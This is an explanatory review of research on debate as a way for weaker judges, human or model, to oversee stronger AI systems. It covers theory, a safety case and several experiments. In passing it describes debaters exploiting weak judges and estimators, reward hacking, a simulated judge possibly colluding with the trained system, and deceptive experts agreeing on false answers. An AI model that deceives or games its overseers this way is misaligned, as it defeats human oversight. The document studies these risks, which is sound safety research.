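The corrected theorem still leaves a large gap between theory and training. Bob may need much more computation than Alice, because he must consider every combination of true and false subclaims. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to spread a long argument over many rounds. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that nobody can run in practice because it needs the true answers, so the proof shows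 that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it.

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, since the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can build up. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute questioned this, saying he thought many researchers would be surprised to learn that obfuscation need not make a protocol accept false arguments, only reject some true ones. Barnes replied that a judge could already stay safe by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated, so she had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

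They do agree that it is an important open question how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes said the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. This makes the 2020 examples weaker evidence against debate in general, since a different honest argument might have won.

If arguments have to be sturdy anyway, an opposing debater may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Their single-prover protocols work for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong. If the result can withstand errors in 1% of the answers, the protocol needs on the order of 100 human judgements, however many the full computation uses. They also cite a proof that no such protocol can work for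 every computation, because when the result depends on every human answer, someone has to check them all.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with models trained by reinforcement learning. The models in both roles started as Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and debated questions about QuALITY stories, with larger language models checking the final claims. Guan and Hou found that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the models instead exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradual training can learn, and say the models' small size isn't the only cause.

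This is a warning about training, but weak evidence against the protocol. A model this small may be unable to break down a claim or state a sensible probability, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The rewards also differed from those in the theorem, because Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the verdicts on subclaims and partly rewarded the prover for reaching correct answers. Stories are also a poor test of obfuscation, just as they are a poor test of cross-examination.

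### What the 2025 safety case still requires of human judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI system that is trained with prover-estimator debate and does research inside an AI company. They list the assumptions the argument depends on, but leave the space for evidence of stability blank.

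Even if the protocol works perfectly, people still have to judge the final claims correctly. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because the prover both writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it can steer every debate towards claims that people tend to misjudge. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined a judge who finds negatively worded claims improbable. The other debater, which assigns probabilities to the subclaims, could try to predict the judge's biased verdicts, but its probabilities might then contradict one another, and the prover would profit from the contradictions. Irving agreed that human bias was a big issue.

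Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring such errors in trial debates on subjects like mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. But people who judge mathematics well may still misjudge questions with no known answer, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements, on which people may be more biased. It might also help to have better tools, choose judges better, or let debaters block claims people are likely to get wrong.

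Prover-estimator debate also has no cross-examination, so a judge who sees only the last claim wouldn't notice if a word had changed meaning during the debate. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two methods.

As in the 2018 proposal, a model that predicts people's verdicts stands in for them during training. This simulated judge must not have large systematic errors of its own or deliberately misrepresent people's views, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues point out that it doesn't need to be more capable than a person. Developers could therefore use a weaker model and test whether it could deceive in this way.

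## Weaker language models as judges of stronger ones

A weaker model can stand in for human judges only if it decides debates between stronger models correctly. Khan and colleagues' model judges did much better with debate than without it, but the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. A judge that lacks ability rather than information may see every line of a faulty program and still be unable to tell whether an objection to the program is right.

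### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question two possible answers. For three datasets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. For the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These six covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, formal logic, mathematics, graduate-level science, and college-level problems with images.

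Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debates lasted three rounds, and for each turn the debater submitted the most persuasive of four attempts.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. Kenton and colleagues considered consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also compared debate with a harder baseline, in which each judge answered the questions alone.

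| Judge | Debate against answering alone, with the article hidden | Debate against answering alone, with the whole text problem visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When there was an article, every judge did best by reading it directly, so debate never fully made up for the missing text. On the text problems that judges could see in full, only one of the four judges gained from debate, and that result (p = 0.037) would not be significant after correcting for four tests. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image problems, and debate made no significant difference there (p = 0.11).

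Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so its results reveal little about supervising stronger models. For the other two judges, the benefit was small or absent, possibly because developers train and test models mainly on answering questions, which makes judging a debate an unfamiliar task. Asking the judges to reason step by step before their verdicts made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The researchers suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They suggest training judges on debates, but they didn't try it.

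More persuasive debaters made judges somewhat more accurate when the article was hidden, but the choice of debater made almost no difference when judges could see the problem.

Kenton and colleagues also compared consultancy and debate when the expert picks its own side. They reused existing sessions, selecting those in which the expert's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. The expert's direct answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the visible text problems and 71% of the image problems. In the debates, an opponent argued for the other answer.

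Judges accepted a consultant's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, they rejected many more wrong answers but also more right ones. If the expert is right 84% of the time, a one-point drop in accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of more than five points on its wrong ones. The weaker judges were therefore less accurate overall with debate than with a consultant that chose its own side. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage to using debate in training, because a judge that accepts whatever answer the expert chooses will reward its mistakes.

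### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested a format in which no model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. They call it proposer-critic debate:

1. One model, the proposer, solves a problem.
2. A second model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it.
3. Both write two rounds of arguments, at the same time in each round. Neither can change its position.
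4. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct.

The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended the same solution without a critic.

The problems were 976 programming tasks from the CodeContests+ dataset and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A correct program has to pass a set of hidden tests. To solve a puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid.

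Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. To calculate it, take one label, such as "correct". Let c be the number of times the judge used the label rightly, w the number of times it used it wrongly, and m the number of times it should have used it but didn't. The F1 score for that label is

F1 = 2c / (2c + w + m).

Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 74 out of 100 solutions are correct:

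| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 74% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Rejects 13 of the 26 wrong solutions and 4 of the 74 correct ones | 83% | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The second judge is only 9 percentage points more accurate, but its macro-F1 is 32 points higher because the first judge never catches a wrong solution.

The researchers tried five pairings of debaters and judges. The same model played both the proposer and the critic.

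| Debaters (share of problems solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Problems | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Code | +14.0 points (p < 0.001) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Puzzles | +14.0 points (p < 0.001) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Puzzles | +15.7 points (p = 0.003) |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Code | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) |
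| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Code | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) |

The first gain was only 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues treat this figure as more reliable. The gains in the three successful pairings therefore ranged from about 7 to 16 points. In the other two pairings, the experiment could have missed a benefit smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

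Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

The critic helped because it examined the proposer's solution, not simply because it was a second model. On the code problems, the researchers also tried two consultants, each of which solved the problem and defended its own solution without seeing the other's. Compared with one consultant, this made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

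### A better critic and a judge who checks

One of two differences between the pairings where debate worked and those where it didn't was how much better the critic was than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues measured this by comparing the critic's agree-or-disagree decisions with the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the solution. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was slightly worse than the judge in one and less than a point better in the other.

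A judge gains only if the critic is better than the judge at checking solutions. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that wasn't enough on its own. The models solved 60–74% of the problems and were right 76–91% of the time when checking a solution.

The second difference was how judges used the critic's claims. If the critic says that a program fails on an empty list, a careful judge traces what the program does with one, while a careless judge notes the concern and then decides which side sounded more convincing. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

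| Judge | Checked for itself after a consultancy | Checked for itself after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The last two judges checked less once a critic was involved, the opposite of what debate is meant to achieve. But both had critics that were no better than they were, so the experiment can't show which problem mattered more. With only five pairings, some other difference between the models could explain the split. Elasky and colleagues describe the two conditions as a hypothesis that fits their results.

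In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer would have done about as well using the critic's opinion directly. The judge's checking would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead it, but these critics were not trained to win debates.

Later arguments added nothing measurable. When judges saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, they gave the same verdict as after the full debate 94–99% of the time in the successful pairings. Elasky and colleagues think that once a judge has seen the objection and will check it, more argument rarely changes its verdict. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. A single critique would also take less compute. But rebuttals might still matter in training, since a critic could learn to invent flaws if no one can reply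 to it.

The benefit also shrank with a better judge. Elasky and colleagues gave the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B to a judge of the same size, and tested both judges with the original and simpler instructions.

| Judge and instructions | Macro-F1 after open consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7.3 points |
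| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

With simpler instructions, the debate scores barely changed, while the consultancy scores caught up. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example, which led the smaller judge to overrule correct solutions. About half of the 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that made consultancy worse. But the simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a form that the software couldn't read.

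Faulty test questions can also distort such results. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to errors in the tasks. One task asked for every date in a range, including the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge sensibly accepted them, and the test marked them wrong. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

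### Experts who try to agree

A weak judge might do better if it didn't have to choose between two opposing cases at all. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a format based on mediation, in which the experts try to settle the question between themselves:

1. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each explains its answer.
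2. Each reads the other's explanation and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, step or smaller question that the disagreement depends on.
3. Each reconsiders how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives an answer.

In the debates used for comparison, the same models had to defend their original answers for all five turns. The multiple-choice questions came from three collections of expert-level problems. The researchers kept only the 620 cases in which one model was initially right and the other was wrong. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

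| Experts | Judge alone | Two separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution | The more accurate expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average, and in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set. The gain was much smaller for one pair of experts (4.3 points) than for the other (21.3 points).

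Debate did very badly here. It raised accuracy from about 20% to 49%, but one of the two experts always started with the right answer, so a judge picking between their answers at random would have scored 50%. Giving the judge the two answers without a debate could therefore have produced the same gain. Two consultants who never responded to each other worked better than debate.

The results also show little about the judge's ability, because the experts agreed in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The final accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the experts settled on the right answer. They did slightly worse on average than a judge who always believed the more accurate model, although a real supervisor might not know which model that was.

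Both experts can settle on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. One risk is that a model gives way too easily. GPT-4o adopted the answer of its partner, Claude Sonnet 4, in about 86% of its turns. In doing so it sometimes corrected a mistake and sometimes abandoned a right answer, so the outcome depended mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.

Disagreement resolution lost its advantage over debate when the judges were better. For the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone on each question set. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. The researchers explain that a stronger judge can extract useful information from a dispute, whereas a judge who accepts the experts' agreement gains little from being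 stronger. The experiment needs repeating because the result comes from one pair of experts and the differences are modest.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they consider both formats similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But that assumption leaves out the main situation debate is designed for, in which the experts may be deceptive. Two deceptive models in a cooperative discussion could agree on a false answer, and the judges in this experiment would almost certainly have accepted it.

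### Judges who start with a belief

Judges may also do badly because they are already convinced of the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues studied this with people and models, using claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers.

Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably exceed the speed of sound. The researchers used the answers to ensure that roughly half of the judges started with the right general belief and half with the wrong one. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and then concluded that they weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked is more likely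 to believe the second.

The person then read a debate or questioned a consultant about the two statements, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the experts, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Including both kinds of judge makes it possible to see whether debate corrects mistakes or creates them.

| Format | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
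|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small decline after consultancy was not (p = 1.0). Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy and from 58% to 68% after debate.

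The comparison between the two formats is less clear than the separate results suggest. The accuracy of people who read debates started 10 points lower than that of people who questioned a consultant, and finished only 9 points higher. With groups this small, that final difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.25 in a simple test).

Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. Afterwards, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

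The models started out knowing much more than the people. This table gives the results for judges the researchers had not told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
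| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B became significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, so it is weak evidence that debate harmed that judge. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = 0.041).

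The researchers then gave models a general belief, either right or wrong, in their instructions. This time, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%. So the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping for its results. More worryingly, debate seemed to strengthen whatever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given. The model's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was right, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was wrong.

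These changes are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the judge both to answer from the given point of view and to revise it for a good enough reason. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Larger panels of model judges were not significantly more accurate. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts in groups of three, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). In panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of assigning personalities.

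### Why the studies disagree

The four studies asked different questions, and their results conflict less than the headlines suggest.

| Study | Problems | What the researchers compared debate with | Measure | Ability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Nine datasets, six with everything visible | Consultancy, and the judge answering alone | Accuracy | From none to large |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and grid puzzles | Open consultancy | Macro-F1 | Judges solved 9 to 50 percentage points fewer problems |
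| Jiang and colleagues | Expert questions that divided two models | Disagreement resolution | Accuracy | Judges scored about 20% alone, the better experts about 65% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claims about science and technology | The judge's earlier answer, and consultancy | Change in accuracy | Small for leading models, larger for people and small models |

The most important difference is probably the second speaker's role. In the other protocols, each answer always had one defender, so a judge could learn nothing from the disagreement itself and had to work out whose argument was better. In proposer-critic debate, the critic gave its own opinion, which was usually right, so a judge could benefit from it even without understanding much of the argument. This would explain why the opening statement produced the whole gain. These results are therefore good evidence for getting an independent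 second opinion, but weaker evidence that a judge can find the truth between two determined opponents.

Some problems are also easier to check. A judge that doubts a program can trace it with the input the critic suggests, and a judge that doubts a puzzle solution can test the proposed rule on the example grids. But a judge that doesn't know what American aviation policy was in the 1970s can't work it out by reasoning, so it has to decide whom to trust.

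The judge's prior knowledge also matters. Most of the leading models in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right at least 85% of the time before the debate, so they had little room to improve. Khan and colleagues' model judge, which couldn't see the story, started at 48% accuracy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, and less well when it has to change their minds. This might also explain why people gained more than most models, though people and models differ in many other ways.

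As the earlier example showed, a modest rise in accuracy can correspond to a large rise in macro-F1, so a 14-point gain in one study may not be a bigger improvement than a 5-point gain in another study using a different measure.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate could harm both very weak judges and judges close to the debaters' level, as did Carro and colleagues. This suggests that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. A general ranking of models is a poor way to find that range. For example, Qwen3-4B was about as good as its much larger critic at recognising correct programs. Before using debate, a developer would need to compare the critic and the judge on the kind of problem they will face.

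None of these four studies trained models to debate, so the dishonest debaters may have been much less skilful than trained ones would be. Carro and colleagues cite two training experiments from 2026. Kenton and others found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. Wells and others found that training with a weaker judge improved answers to mathematical problems, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

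### When the gap keeps growing

Developers may eventually need to supervise systems much further ahead of the judge than any of these debaters. One proposal is to work in stages, with a trusted model supervising a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would succeed.

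One study treated supervision as a game between a weaker and a stronger player, and gave each player an Elo rating for skill at that game. In its model, a system's skill stays flat while the system is too weak to do the task, rises as its general ability increases, and levels off once it has mastered the task. The study fitted this relationship for debate and three other games, then calculated how many stages of supervision would give the best chance of success.

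With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about identifying hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead would win about 91% of games. Debate did much better than the other games, but the games are so different that this doesn't prove debate is the best way to supervise a given task. Engels and colleagues found that all four success rates fell further when the supervised systems were stronger.

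This is compatible with Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped less when the judge was stronger. They measured how much debate improved on the judge's performance with only the proposer's help, while Engels and colleagues estimated how often supervision succeeds. A weak judge has more to gain from debate, but it can gain a great deal and still fail often. A developer relying on a chain of debates with a 51.7% success rate would fail almost as often as succeed.
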